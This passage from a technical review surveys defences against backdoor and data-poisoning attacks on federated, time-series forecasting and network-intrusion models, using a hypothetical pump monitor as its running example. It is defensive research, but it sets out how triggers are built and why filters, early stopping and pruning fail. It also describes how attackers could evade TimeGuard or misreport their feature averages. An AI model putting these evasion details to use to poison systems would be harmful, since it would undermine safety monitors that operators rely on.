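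### Shadow learning

The first model, the backbone, trains on updates from all clients, with no defence. Unlike the backbone Lin and colleagues use, it is not frozen. It keeps up with changing data but also learns the backdoor. The second, the shadow model, trains for a short time and only on updates from clients that pass a filter.

Suppose the defender knows that the target label is "1". The server tracks the backbone's training accuracy on that label. Once the accuracy changes by less than 0.05% between rounds, each client sends the server the average of the backbone's internal features for its own examples labelled "1". The server uses these averages to remove suspicious clients, then starts training a shadow model from random weights on the remaining clients' data. Training stops when the shadow model's accuracy on "1" levels off in the same way. If the backbone's accuracy on "1" later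 jumps by more than 2%, the server treats the label's data as changed, discards the shadow model and trains a new one once the backbone's accuracy levels off again.

When the system is in use, every input goes to the backbone first. If the backbone outputs "7", the system accepts it, but if it outputs "1", the input goes to the shadow model, whose output is final. The backbone should misclassify a 7 containing the trigger as "1", and the shadow model should then correct the error.

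The filter can be any method that works on what clients send. Wang and colleagues use SPECTRE, which rescales the features so that honest clients vary equally in every direction. Suppose the honest averages have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the poisoned averages lie 1 unit away in the second direction. The larger variation hides this difference before rescaling, but afterwards the poisoned averages are ten standard deviations away. SPECTRE estimates the honest variation with a method that resists outliers, because an ordinary estimate would include the poisoned averages, and rescaling with it could hide them.

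The server then removes the highest-scoring clients, up to 1.5 times the largest malicious share it expects. If it expects at most 25%, it can remove 37.5% of clients. If those include 90% of the malicious clients, the malicious share of the remainder falls to 4%, close to the level at which early stopping worked. In the experiments, the expected maximum was always set to the true share. A real defender would have to guess it, and a low guess would leave more attackers in.

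If the target label is unknown, the server trains a shadow model and a filter for every label it might be. After 50 rounds, it keeps only the 20% of labels for which the suspicious clients stand out most from the others. With 30% malicious clients on EMNIST, this method always found the target when the defender could rule out at least one of the ten labels, and average ASR was close to zero. When the defender could rule out none, it did slightly worse. An attacker who planted backdoors for several labels might get past this defence, because it keeps only 20% of the labels.

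### Results on fixed data

The table shows ASR (%) on fixed data, alongside the best competing result in each case. The figures at 15% and 45% come from shorter runs than the leakage experiment; Wang and colleagues report 1,200 rounds for EMNIST.

| Benchmark | Shadow learning, 3% malicious | Best other, 15% | Shadow learning, 15% | Best other, 45% | Shadow learning, 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
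| EMNIST | 0.13 | 98.73 | 0.67 | 98.84 | 5.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 75.75 | 1.40 | 88.91 | 18.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.7 | 79.78 | 7.65 | 82.51 | 22.47 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.0 | 55.19 | 7.20 | 62.79 | 15.19 |

On EMNIST, shadow learning cut ASR by 95 to 99% and lowered accuracy by at most half a point. It worked less well on photographs, which the model learns more slowly, giving it more time to learn the backdoor. The comparison somewhat favours shadow learning, because the other defences trained to the end. When Wang and colleagues stopped SPECTRE early on fixed EMNIST data, it also balanced accuracy and ASR well, though not as well as the full shadow learning system.

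The defence also worked against other triggers. Of these, the most similar to the ripple in the pump example was a sine wave across the whole image, for which ASR was between 0 and 5.85%, depending on the share of malicious clients.

Differences between clients raised ASR more. When each client kept the digits of its original writer, ASR reached 3.07% with 15% malicious clients and 11.06% with 45%. A simpler version, in which clients send one average over all their images instead of one for the target label, did much worse, with an ASR of 57 to 74%. Pumping stations also differ from one another, so the simpler version would probably be a poor choice for them.

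### Results on changing data

In another test, with 15% malicious clients, Wang and colleagues cut the number of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s in EMNIST to a tenth after 400 rounds. Shadow learning kept 99.72% accuracy with an ASR of 1.03%. Using the shadow model for every prediction was much less accurate, because it had been trained on too few of the scarce digits, while the backbone retained what it had learned about them in the first 400 rounds. Starting again every 400 rounds with SPECTRE alone did worse still.

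A harder test reduced the honest clients' examples of the target label while the attackers kept all of theirs. At first every client has ten images labelled "1", so the poisoned share of that label is the same as the malicious share of clients, 15%. If honest clients have only one each, the poisoned share is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 10}{0.15 \times 10 + 0.85 \times 1} \approx 64\%$$

ASR rose to 74.58%. A looser stopping rule, which ended the shadow model's training sooner, reduced it to 33.78% but also lowered accuracy by about one point. At an intermediate stage, with five images per honest client, the same change lowered ASR from 14.71% to 4.18%. Wang and colleagues say attackers' data would rarely stay fixed like this in practice, but an attacker has no reason to send less poisoned data because honest examples have become scarce.

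All these changes were abrupt, but a pump wears slowly. The server checks for a change in accuracy of more than 2% between consecutive rounds, so accuracy could fall by 0.1 points a round for 100 rounds, ten points in all, without triggering retraining. The backbone might also adapt so smoothly that its accuracy never changed, but the shadow model would still go out of date.

The pump monitor raises another difficulty because its target label is "normal". With ten digits, the backbone classifies about nine inputs out of ten by itself, but a pump runs normally nearly all the time, so nearly every input would go to the shadow model. The stopping rule also uses only accuracy on the target label. A shadow model that labelled everything "normal" would score 100%, and training might stop before the model had learned to recognise a fault.

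### What the filter has to assume

Wang and colleagues prove that the filter works in an idealised setting. They assume that the averages from honest and malicious clients follow two multivariate normal distributions, that the malicious averages vary less, and that the two centres are far apart relative to the variation among the honest averages. With enough clients, the filter then has at least a 90% probability of reducing the malicious share from $\alpha$ to a constant times $\alpha^m$, where $m$ can be larger if the centres are farther apart. For $\alpha = 15\%$ and $m = 3$, $\alpha^m$ is about 0.3%.

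The number of clients the theorem requires grows at least as fast as $d^2/\alpha^3$, where $d$ is now the number of dimensions. With 32 dimensions and 15% malicious clients, that is about 300,000 clients a round, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiments used 50, so the theorem supports the idea behind the filter but does not explain its success there. The 90% chance of working is also for a single filter. If a system built ten in turn and each independently had exactly a 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten worked would be only 35%.

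In a second result, early stopping tolerates a poisoned share of up to $1/(4(L-1))$ for $L$ classes, which is 2.8% for ten classes and 25% for two. The result applies to a two-layer network and data in tight, well-separated clusters.

The filter's practical weakness is that it relies on malicious clients to report their own averages truthfully. Wang and colleagues let attackers choose their training data but assume that they otherwise follow the rules, and suggest that trusted hardware could enforce this. The assumption suits a compromised sensor connected to an uncompromised computer. An attacker who also controls the computer can train on poisoned readings and report an average from clean ones. Wang and colleagues did test clients that trained poisoned features to resemble clean ones, and ASR on EMNIST was at most 7.02%, but that test did not cover clients that misreport their averages.

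### Retraining and the data it forgets

Wang and colleagues say they want good performance on the current data. Continual learning also requires it on earlier data, so their work is not quite continual learning, despite the title of its first version. The published version is called *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2023). The difference could be serious for pumps, because a shadow model trained from scratch in July cannot learn to recognise faults that occur only in winter unless the stations have kept their January readings.

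Starting from scratch also requires more time and data transfer from the clients. While a shadow model is training, each selected client trains two models instead of one. Wang and colleagues report about 1,000 CPU-core hours on a server for all their experiments, but no computing time per device. Their CIFAR-10 set-up allows a rough estimate of data transfer. With 500 clients and 50 selected each round, a client takes part in about five rounds out of 50. Training ten shadow models for an unknown label would then mean about 50 downloads and 50 uploads of a full model. *SacFL* (Zhong, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of ResNet18 as 43.73 MB, so each client would transfer about 4.4 GB before the server had narrowed down the labels. With LeNet, an older and much smaller network of 177 KB, the total would be about 18 MB. The extra training and data transfer might therefore be acceptable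 for a small sensor model, at least where retraining is rare.

In Ur Rehman and colleagues' experiments, each client made 100 passes through its local data in each of 15 rounds, or 1,500 passes per period. They describe this as an upper bound for a machine powerful enough to coordinate the training. They found that updating the old model while retaining some old examples gave a good balance between accuracy and time. This approach conflicts with shadow learning, which starts from random weights because an old model may already contain the backdoor.

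### Defences since shadow learning

In *Tailoring Attacks To Federated Continual Learning Models*, Trinh (2023) noted that nobody had yet applied the standard attacks to federated continual learners, and tried several, including a backdoor, on CIFAR-100.

SacFL, by Zhong, Bao and colleagues (not the Zhong and colleagues who ran the shuffled-digit experiments), defends learners that do have to retain old tasks. It splits the model into a large shared encoder and a small final part for each task, the decoder. Clients store only the decoders from old tasks, which reduces storage for LeNet from 177 KB to 4 KB. When a client's encoder changes sharply, the server combines the new encoder with the old decoders and tests them on public data resembling the old tasks. If accuracy falls by more than 40% of its previous value on average, the server treats the new task as an attack. The client then limits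 further changes to the encoder, and the server switches to Krum, which Multi-Krum builds on.

Zhong, Bao and colleagues tested this against backdoors on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The initial falls were 61% and 70% for the poisoned task, and 22% and 33% for a clean task that followed it. They chose the 40% threshold from these same experiments and from others on wrongly labelled data, where one clean task reached 39%. A larger problem is that the test measures only clean accuracy. It caught backdoors that did obvious damage, but it should miss one that leaves clean accuracy intact.

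With SacFL's defence, average accuracy was 41% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on FashionMNIST, compared with 39% and 30% for the best alternatives. The two-point difference on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between runs. The paper does not report attack success rate (ASR), so the backdoor may still have worked. SacFL also handled Chinese news articles, but only without an attack.

Experiments on network traffic are less encouraging. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested federated attack detectors with ten clients, up to two of them malicious. The trigger added a fixed amount to some of the traffic features so that the detector would label attacks harmless. Their defence, RepGuard, trains a reference model on trusted data held by the server and keeps the clients whose models behave most like it. RepGuard added 8 to 10 seconds of server time to about 230 seconds of client training,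 so filtering itself can take little time.

RepGuard worked only against weak triggers. At a trigger strength of 0.5, it cut ASR from 40% to 10%, but at strengths of 2 and above, ASR was close to 100% with or without it. At a strength of 5, ASR stayed between 93 and 97% with every main defence tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and at about 100% on NF-ToN-IoT. The defences helped on a third dataset, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, where they cut ASR from 99.9% to between 40 and 59%.

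A stronger trigger is harder to stop, even though Wang and colleagues proved that poison is easier to filter when it lies further from the clean data. This is probably because RepGuard evaluates each client's model on clean examples, where a backdoor hardly shows, while SPECTRE uses averages that include the poisoned examples. SPECTRE might therefore do better on this traffic, if the malicious clients reported truthfully. Tusar and Sazid trained for only three to five rounds, so their strong triggers succeeded long before slow leakage could have made much difference.

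## Time-series experiments with defences built for classification

The most direct evidence on how these defences handle sensor readings comes from models trained once and then left unchanged. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 defences to time-series forecasting and found that most had little effect. (They are not the Nguyen and colleagues who attacked prompt-based learners.) One of the failures was anti-backdoor learning, which had worked well in an earlier study of time-series classification. Comparing the two studies helps to distinguish problems caused by sensor data from those caused by forecasting.

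### How a backdoor bends a forecast

A forecasting model reads a window of recent values on every channel and predicts the next few. In the main experiments, it read 12 values per channel and predicted the next 12. Nobody has to label the training data, because the readings that follow each window serve as the correct answers. An attacker who can alter stored readings therefore controls both the inputs and the answers.

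The attacker picks a moment $t$ and some of the channels. On those channels, the attacker overwrites the readings just before $t$ with the trigger and the readings from $t$ onwards with

$$x_{t+k} = b + p_k$$

where $b$ is the last reading before the trigger and $p_k$ is a fixed shape. Suppose the shape is +0.1, +0.2, +0.1 and the channel is a pump's pressure. If the pressure was 5.0 bar before the trigger, the false readings are 5.1, 5.2 and 5.1. If it was 3.0 bar, they are 3.1, 3.2 and 3.1. Once the model has learned the rule, the attacker can insert the trigger into live readings and the forecast will follow the shape, hiding a coming drop in pressure. Forecasts for the other channels should stay normal.

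Activation clustering and Neural Cleanse check each possible label in turn. Nguyen and colleagues considered such methods unsuitable because this backdoor has no target label. Some of the defences they tested normally compare examples within a class, so for these they created artificial classes with k-means, trying 5, 10 and 20 groups. A real defender could not see which number worked best against an unknown attack, so the tests, if anything, overstated how well these methods would work in practice.

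The three main datasets were PEMS03, with 358 road-traffic sensors; Weather, with 21 channels; and ETTm1, with the oil temperature of an electricity transformer and six measures of its load. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks of different designs (FEDformer, SimpleTM and TimesNet) on each dataset. By default the attacker poisoned 3% of time steps and 30% of channels. The simplest attack used one fixed random trigger, and the most advanced, BackTime, used a second network to design a different trigger for each moment.

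### Scoring a defence without a success rate

Without a target label there is no attack success rate either. Nguyen and colleagues measure two average errors instead. The clean error $C$ is the average distance between the forecast and the true values when there is no trigger, and should be low. The attack error $P$ is the average distance between the forecast and the *attacker's* values when the trigger is present, and should be high. They combine the two into a forecasting defence effectiveness rating (FDER):

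$$\mathrm{FDER} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \max\left(0,\, 1-\frac{P_0}{P}\right) - \max\left(0,\, 1-\frac{C_0}{C}\right)\right]$$

$P_0$ and $C_0$ are the errors of the backdoored model without a defence. A defence that has no effect scores 0.5, and one that doubles the attack error without increasing the error on clean forecasts scores 0.75.

When PDB defended FEDformer against a fixed trigger on the traffic data, for example, the attack error rose from 14.959 to 25.809, a gain of $1 - 14.959/25.809 = 0.420$. The clean error rose from 16.286 to 16.774, a loss of 0.029. The score is therefore $(1 + 0.420 - 0.029)/2 = 0.696$.

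The table gives the scores on the traffic data, averaged over the three networks, for the ten defences that act before, during or after training. The last row is TimeGuard, Nguyen and colleagues' new method.

| Defence | What it does | Needs trusted clean data? | FDER, fixed trigger | FDER, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Removes outliers in internal features | No | 0.502 | 0.539 |
| TED | Tracks how an example's neighbours change from layer to layer | Yes | 0.528 | 0.495 |
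| TED++ | Refines TED | Yes | 0.499 | 0.513 |
| IMS | Searches for trigger-like changes and masks the weights that respond | Yes | 0.466 | 0.509 |
| ABL (anti-backdoor learning) | Unlearns examples with suspiciously low loss | No | 0.493 | 0.509 |
| ESTI | Splits the data by loss and isolates the suspicious part | Yes | 0.454 | 0.532 |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on clean data | Yes | 0.625 | 0.594 |
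| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that clean data rarely activate, then fine-tunes | Yes | 0.633 | 0.623 |
| NAD | Fine-tunes with a second copy as teacher | Yes | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| PDB | Plants a backdoor of the defender's own | Yes | 0.693 | 0.639 |
| TimeGuard | Trains on trusted stretches of each channel | No | 0.868 | 0.808 |

The first six rows are close to 0.5. The next four show a partial effect, but all of them need clean data, and their averages hide large differences between networks. With the fixed trigger, PDB scored 0.913 on SimpleTM and 0.470 on TimesNet. Fine-tuning, which used 5% of the training windows, scored 0.832 on FEDformer but only 0.441 on TimesNet, where it also raised the clean error from 19.1 to 22.9. A company could not assume that a defence that worked on one forecasting network would work on another.

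PDB adds a known pattern to the inputs and a known offset to the target outputs during training, then subtracts the offset from the model's outputs when the model is in use. Nguyen and colleagues also gave PDB information that a defender would not have, the length of the attacker's trigger, and say that it does much worse without it.

### Signal dilution

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the filters' failure to what they call channel-level signal dilution. The attacker alters only some channels, but the filters evaluate each window as a whole, so the clean channels dominate the result.

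Suppose a pumping station has ten channels and the attacker poisons three. A detector gives each channel a suspicion score, which for clean data follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Poison raises the score by 2 on the affected channels. If the defender looks at one of those channels alone and flags the top 5% of clean scores, the threshold is 1.64 and the detector catches about 64% of the poison. Averaged over all ten channels, however, the rise is only

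$$\frac{3 \times 2 + 7 \times 0}{10} = 0.6$$

If the ten scores rise and fall together, their average still has a standard deviation of 1, and the detector catches about 15% at the same false-alarm rate.

The example depends on the channels moving together. If their scores varied independently, averaging would also cancel most of the noise, reducing the standard deviation to 0.32, and the detector would still catch about 60%. Channels in a physical system usually move together. For example, rush hour affects many road sensors at once, and a change in demand alters both the pressure and flow of a pump. Dilution should therefore be a real problem for such data.

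The best evidence for this explanation comes from TimeGuard. When Nguyen and colleagues made it accept or reject whole windows instead of single channels, its score on the traffic data fell from 0.868 to 0.478 with the fixed trigger and from 0.808 to 0.507 with BackTime. They also used BackTime to poison every channel, which should remove the dilution, but tested only PDB and TimeGuard that way. Testing Spectral or TED too would have shown whether the filters' performance recovers.

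Dilution cannot fully explain the results, because the filters did better on the weather data with the same share of poisoned channels. On that data, all three scored between 0.61 and 0.65 with a fixed trigger, but were again close to 0.5 with BackTime.

IMS has a related problem. It searches all channels at once for input changes that activate the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the clean channels weaken the search signal and spread the reconstructed trigger across channels the attacker never altered.

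### Loss degeneration

ABL and ESTI depend on poisoned examples reaching a low loss before clean ones do. In forecasting, this early gap mostly disappears, an effect Nguyen and colleagues call training-loss degeneration. When they trained FEDformer on poisoned weather data, the losses on poisoned and clean windows converged within the first few epochs.

They suggest two causes. The first is that the model predicts continuous values. A classifier has to learn to label an image of a bird as an aeroplane, which only the trigger explains. A forecaster has to learn a curve that starts near the last genuine reading, and ordinary windows often continue similarly. Clean and poisoned windows can therefore both reach a low loss early.

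The second cause is that training windows overlap. Each one starts a single time step after the previous one, so the same poisoned readings appear in many windows. A window with 12 input readings and 12 readings to predict covers 24 steps. If the trigger and the false readings together cover 11 steps, then $24 + 11 - 1 = 34$ windows contain at least part of them. The trigger ends where the forecast begins in only one of the 34. Some others contain half a trigger among the values to be predicted, which is hard to forecast and produces a *high* loss. If the attacker starts an injection at 3% of time steps, the average window overlaps about one injection ($34 \times 0.03$). A poisoned channel would then have few entirely clean windows for a loss-based method to find.

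How badly this affects a defence depends on the network. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version of TimeGuard that expands its trusted data by loss alone. Against the fixed trigger on the traffic data, this version scored 0.889 on SimpleTM, not far below the full method's 0.945, but only 0.485 on FEDformer and 0.448 on TimesNet. Poisoned data can therefore still be detected in regression with overlapping windows on some networks, but a defender would need to know in advance which ones.

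### Screening inputs while the model is in use

The remaining three defences, STRIP, TeCo and IBD-PSC, check each input as it arrives. Nguyen and colleagues measured them by AUROC, the probability that a defence rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The best of the three, TeCo, averaged 0.551 over the fixed trigger and BackTime on all three datasets, where guessing would give 0.5.

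Some AUROCs were far below 0.5. IBD-PSC scales up some of the network's weights and treats a forecast as suspicious if it hardly changes. On the weather data with SimpleTM and a fixed trigger, its AUROC was 0.047, so it almost always ranked the triggered input as less suspicious than the clean one. Reversing the rule would have given 0.953, but on TimesNet the AUROC was 0.573, so a defender would not know whether to reverse it.

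STRIP was also slow because it used 100 clean windows to check each input. On the traffic data, 200 forecasts took 2.5 seconds without STRIP and 278 seconds with it, or about 1.4 seconds each. Nguyen and colleagues consider this impractical for real-time use, but it would be tolerable for road sensors that report every five minutes, at least on a server like theirs. Poor detection is the bigger obstacle, since STRIP's AUROC on these data was only 0.518 with the fixed trigger and 0.501 with BackTime, where 0.5 is chance.

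### TimeGuard

TimeGuard responds to dilution by deciding separately for each channel which windows to trust. If an attacker poisons the vibration readings on Monday morning, the model can still learn from Monday's pressure readings. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}\,\ell_{t,c}}{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}}$$

where $\ell_{t,c}$ is the forecasting error for the window at time $t$ on channel $c$, and $m_{t,c}$ is 1 if the defender trusts that window on that channel and 0 otherwise.

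The defender first needs a small trusted set but has no clean data to build it from, so TimeGuard uses two tests to select that set. For the first, it trains a second network for ten epochs to predict past readings from future ones. Nguyen and colleagues expect this to be harder for poisoned windows, because the attacker designed the trigger to predict the false readings, not to be predicted from them. TimeGuard keeps the 20% of windows on which this network's error is lowest.

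This reasoning is weaker for a fixed trigger, because if the same trigger always comes before the same shape, the shape predicts the trigger well. In the experiments, removing the first test lowered the score only slightly, from 0.868 to 0.865 with the fixed trigger and from 0.808 to 0.796 with BackTime.

The second test uses the fact that an attacker repeats similar triggers and shapes, so poisoned windows should resemble one another closely. TimeGuard measures the distance between two windows as

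$$d = 1 - r$$

where $r$ is their correlation, weighted towards the boundary between past and future. A reading two steps from the boundary has 61% of the full weight and one six steps away has about 1%. For each window, TimeGuard averages the distance to its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours and keeps the 20% of windows with the *largest* averages. The initial trusted set contains only windows that pass both tests. If the tests were independent, that would be 4% of each channel.

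The model trains on this set for ten epochs. Over the next 90, TimeGuard gradually expands the trusted share from 20% to 50%. At each step it again favours windows that differ from their neighbours, but now compares them only with untrusted windows, where poison should be concentrated. From these candidates it admits those with the lowest forecasting loss. With one of the recommended settings, the candidates at the end are the most distinctive 62.5% of windows, and the model uses the four-fifths of them with the lowest loss. Selecting windows by loss alone lowered the average scores on the traffic data to 0.607 and 0.586, a much larger effect than removing either of the initial tests.

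Nguyen and colleagues support the second test with a theorem. They approximate the forecaster by a simpler model that averages the answers of similar training windows, and prove that its distance from the attacker's target is at most

$$\frac{N_b\,M\,\varepsilon}{N_p\,e^{-\kappa\sigma^2}} + L\,\sigma$$

Here $N_p$ is the number of poisoned training windows and $\sigma$ is how widely they are spread around the triggered input. $N_b$ is the number of other windows, $\varepsilon$ is the greatest similarity between any of them and the triggered input, and $M$ is the greatest distance between any of their answers and the target. $\kappa$ and $L$ are constants. The bound shrinks as $\sigma$ does, so tightly clustered poison works well.

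The defence depends on the opposite claim, that poison which is not tightly clustered works badly. An upper bound on the error cannot show this, because the true error may be far below it. Nguyen and colleagues tested the claim by modifying BackTime to vary its poisoned windows and make them easier to predict backwards. The attack became only slightly weaker, with its undefended error rising from 14.2 to 15.3, while TimeGuard's score fell from 0.808 to 0.744. An attacker can therefore weaken the defence while losing little attack strength, although TimeGuard still scored well above what the other defences achieved against the original BackTime.

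### What TimeGuard costs and where it falls short

On the traffic data, TimeGuard raised the average clean error by less than 3%, and training with it took 1.58 times as long as training an undefended model. On a set of 2,352 traffic channels, training took about 3.5 times as long, and on one of the three networks TimeGuard did worse than PDB. TimeGuard adds no time once the model is in use.

Results were weakest on the electrical transformer readings, which have only seven channels and are the closest of the main datasets to a small industrial monitor. Against BackTime, TimeGuard averaged 0.652 and PDB 0.648, and TimeGuard raised the clean error by 14%. On FEDformer, TimeGuard scored 0.582, while fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and PDB scored between 0.66 and 0.70. A company with a few hundred windows that it knows to be clean might do better with ordinary fine-tuning.

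A high score also does not mean that forecasts are right when the trigger is present, because the attack error measures distance from the attacker's values, and a wildly wrong forecast is far from those too. On the traffic data, TimesNet with TimeGuard had an attack error of about 40 under all four attacks tested, which may be roughly how far the true values lie from the attacker's. SimpleTM's attack error under the fixed trigger was 174. If the true values were about 40 from the attacker's, SimpleTM's forecasts would have been at least 134 from the truth, compared with a clean error of 17. The attacker could then still ruin the forecast without controlling it. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the error against the true values for triggered inputs, which would show whether this happened.

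Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that TimeGuard may fail if the trigger and the false readings imitate a common pattern, such as a steady rise. Clean windows with that pattern also resemble one another, so the defender must either discard useful data or keep some poison. Lin and colleagues used a pre-trained network to describe images instead of comparing the raw images, but the nearest equivalent for time series did not help TimeGuard. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the correlations with features from TS2Vec, a general method for learning representations of time series, the score on the weather data under BackTime fell from 0.874 to 0.833, and learning the features took about 80,000 seconds.

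Another experiment changed the traffic data at test time by scaling the readings, shifting them or adding a trend. TimeGuard's score stayed between 0.75 and 0.81. The model did not train on the changed data, so this experiment tests robustness to drift, not continual learning.

With monthly updates, the neighbour test could have too little poison to work with. The traffic experiment had roughly 470 injections in its training data, so each poisoned window had plenty of close matches. Suppose a month of pump readings contains only ten, each at a distance of 0.1 from the others and 0.5 from the nearest clean windows. Averaged over 20 neighbours, the distance is

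$$\frac{9 \times 0.1 + 11 \times 0.5}{20} = 0.32$$

instead of 0.1, and the poisoned windows look much less alike. Pooling several months would bring the matches back, provided the company had kept the data.

### When the labels remain

In *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested image defences on time series that still had ordinary labels. They poisoned 10% of the examples and trained ResNet-34 on spoken digits, heartbeats, hand gestures and two image benchmarks. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

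| Dataset | No defence | Fine-pruning | NAD | ABL | E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 98.6 (85.6) | 75.2 (82.2) | 17.1 (79.9) | 8.6 (85.5) | 5.8 (86.1) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.3 (96.9) | 94.6 (86.6) | 16.6 (88.6) | 7.6 (95.4) | 4.6 (95.9) |
| ArabicDigits (speech) | 92.4 (75.0) | 42.4 (61.8) | 30.7 (69.6) | 9.4 (81.5) | 6.5 (82.9) |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 91.0 (90.9) | 36.0 (63.5) | 23.8 (72.5) | 4.2 (92.4) | 3.1 (95.7) |
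| UWave (gestures) | 92.6 (83.0) | 32.5 (72.6) | 21.8 (75.9) | 6.3 (86.7) | 5.7 (90.7) |

ABL worked about as well on time series as on images. It was weakest against TSBA-B, an attack that generates a different faint trigger for each example and still had an ASR of 11 to 24%. E2ABL, the method Jiang and colleagues propose, adds a second output near the start of the network to catch examples whose loss falls fastest, much like the branch Zhu and colleagues used as a trap. It then relabels the most suspicious 1% of examples. On time series, it lowered ASR by a further 1.6 points on average and raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

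Fine-pruning looks better on time series than on images only if one ignores the lost accuracy. On heartbeats, it lowered TSBA-B's success rate from 98.7 to 58.7%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 98.1 to 63.5%. An earlier study by the same group, *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022), used more cautious pruning, which lowered accuracy on heartbeats by only 1.7 points but the attack's success rate by only 6.1. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but pruning seems to remove this backdoor only by removing much of what the model has learned.

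The 2022 study also compared types of trigger on 13 datasets. Neural Cleanse almost eliminated simple fixed patterns, but these had worked only about half the time even without a defence. Jiang and colleagues suggest that they worked poorly because a short series with few channels has less room for a trigger than an image does, and because sudden jumps are hard to distinguish from the signal's own peaks. Neither Neural Cleanse nor two pruning methods lowered the success rate of generated triggers by as much as ten points.

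Small datasets cause another difficulty. In *TrojanTime*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that finds the examples that most strongly activate the network's later layers and then unlearns them. On heartbeat data, average ASR fell from 74.9% to 15.1% and accuracy hardly changed. On Coffee, a two-class dataset with about 20 to 30 training examples, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 54.2%. Two of the six Coffee runs ended with an ASR of zero and an accuracy of 46.4%, the score a model would get by giving every example the same label. A company may have just as few examples of a rare machine fault.

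### Separating the data from the task

ABL's success on labelled time series shows that sensor-like data alone do not make it fail. The most likely causes of its failure in the forecasting experiments are the two that Nguyen and colleagues identify, continuous answers and overlapping windows. However, other differences between the experiments could also explain the result. Jiang and colleagues poisoned 10% of whole examples, while Nguyen and colleagues poisoned 3% of time steps on 30% of channels, and the attacks and networks differed too. A better test would cut one sensor record into windows, plant the same trigger, and train one model to label the windows and another to forecast from them, each with and without overlap.

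This is mildly encouraging for the pump monitor. Its labels are discrete and its one-minute windows need not overlap, so ABL may keep the early gap in loss that it needs. Dilution is harder to avoid because it depends on how many channels the attacker alters, not on what the model predicts. The classification experiments provide little evidence about dilution, since TSBA-B can alter every channel of an example, whereas an attacker at the pump controls only the vibration sensor, one of three channels.

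## Network-traffic experiments with models trained once

An intrusion detector, which labels network traffic as harmless or malicious, also takes many columns as input, and a trigger may occupy only one of them. Dilution could hide the trigger, as in the forecasting experiments. But each column in network data has a known meaning, so an analyst who learns which column drives a decision can often judge whether the decision should depend on that column.

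### What a flow record contains

A flow record summarises packets that pass one point in the network within a certain time and share the same addresses, ports and protocol (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2026, *CESNET-TimeSeries26*). A record might contain "TCP, port 443, 12 packets, 8,400 bytes, 1.5 seconds", but none of the packets' content.

Some columns hold numbers and others hold categories, such as the 13 connection states in the records that Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) used in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*. They combined the connections of each internal address and port over 30 seconds into one example, made of counts, sums, minima and maxima.

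Many of these columns depend on one another, whereas an attacker can change one pixel of an image without changing the others. The packets in the record above average 700 bytes. If an attacker adds a 1,000-byte packet, the packet count, byte count and average all change, and perhaps the duration too.

The time-to-live (TTL) is easier to control. It is a number in each packet that every router lowers by one, so that lost packets do not circulate forever. The sender chooses the starting value, so an attacker can make it part of a trigger without breaking any network rules. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl and colleagues, 2019) did this by changing the TTL of a flow's first packet by one. Packets in a normal flow nearly always have the same TTL. The TTL varied within only 965 of more than 2.3 million flows in the CIC-IDS-2017 benchmark, and within seven of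 more than two million in UNSW-NB15.

Bachl and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor from a neural network with pruning and fine-tuning, two defences developed for images. Pruning failed, apparently because most neurons handled both the backdoor and ordinary traffic. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only slightly and took more computation than training a new model.

### Tracing a backdoor to one field

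In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) had more success with a similar trigger. They used simulated traffic from a small company and a neural network with 121 inputs, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The highest TTL in a flow was normally between 62 and 64. They set it to 66 in 1% of the data, half of it harmless and half malicious, and relabelled the malicious flows as harmless.

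The trained model had an accuracy of 99.38% on clean data. Its "poison accuracy" of 99.86% is really the ASR for triggered malicious flows.

To find the trigger, Høyheim and colleagues calculate how much each field contributes to each decision. Their network uses ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. For any single flow $i$, the whole network therefore reduces to a linear formula:

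$$h_i = \beta_{i0} + \sum_j \beta_{ij}x_{ij}, \qquad \phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}x_{ij}$$

Here $h_i$ is the score that the network converts into a probability, $x_{ij}$ is the value of field $j$, and $\phi_{ij}$ is that field's contribution. The coefficients $\beta_{ij}$ vary from flow to flow because different neurons are active. Suppose a positive score means "malicious", the TTL contributes −6 and everything else adds up to +4. The total is −2, or a 12% probability that the flow is malicious. Without the TTL's contribution, the probability would be 98%.

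They calculate these contributions for flows that the model classified as harmless, reduce them to fewer dimensions and group them with HDBSCAN. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN finds dense groups without needing their number in advance, and it can leave outliers unassigned. They then compare each field's average contribution in the smaller groups with its average in the largest group, which they take to represent normal behaviour.

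HDBSCAN found two groups of flows, which differed most in their highest TTL. This value was 66 in all 3,233 flows in the smaller group and in three of the 38,642 in the larger one. An analyst would find this suspicious, because TTL is a weak sign of whether traffic is malicious. To check, Høyheim and colleagues set the value to 66 in other malicious flows, and the share that the model caught fell from 91.34% to 5.19%.

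Triggered flows make up 7.7% of these two groups, although only 1% of the data had the trigger. Either HDBSCAN left out many clean flows as outliers or the sample contained extra poison, which would have made the group easier to find.

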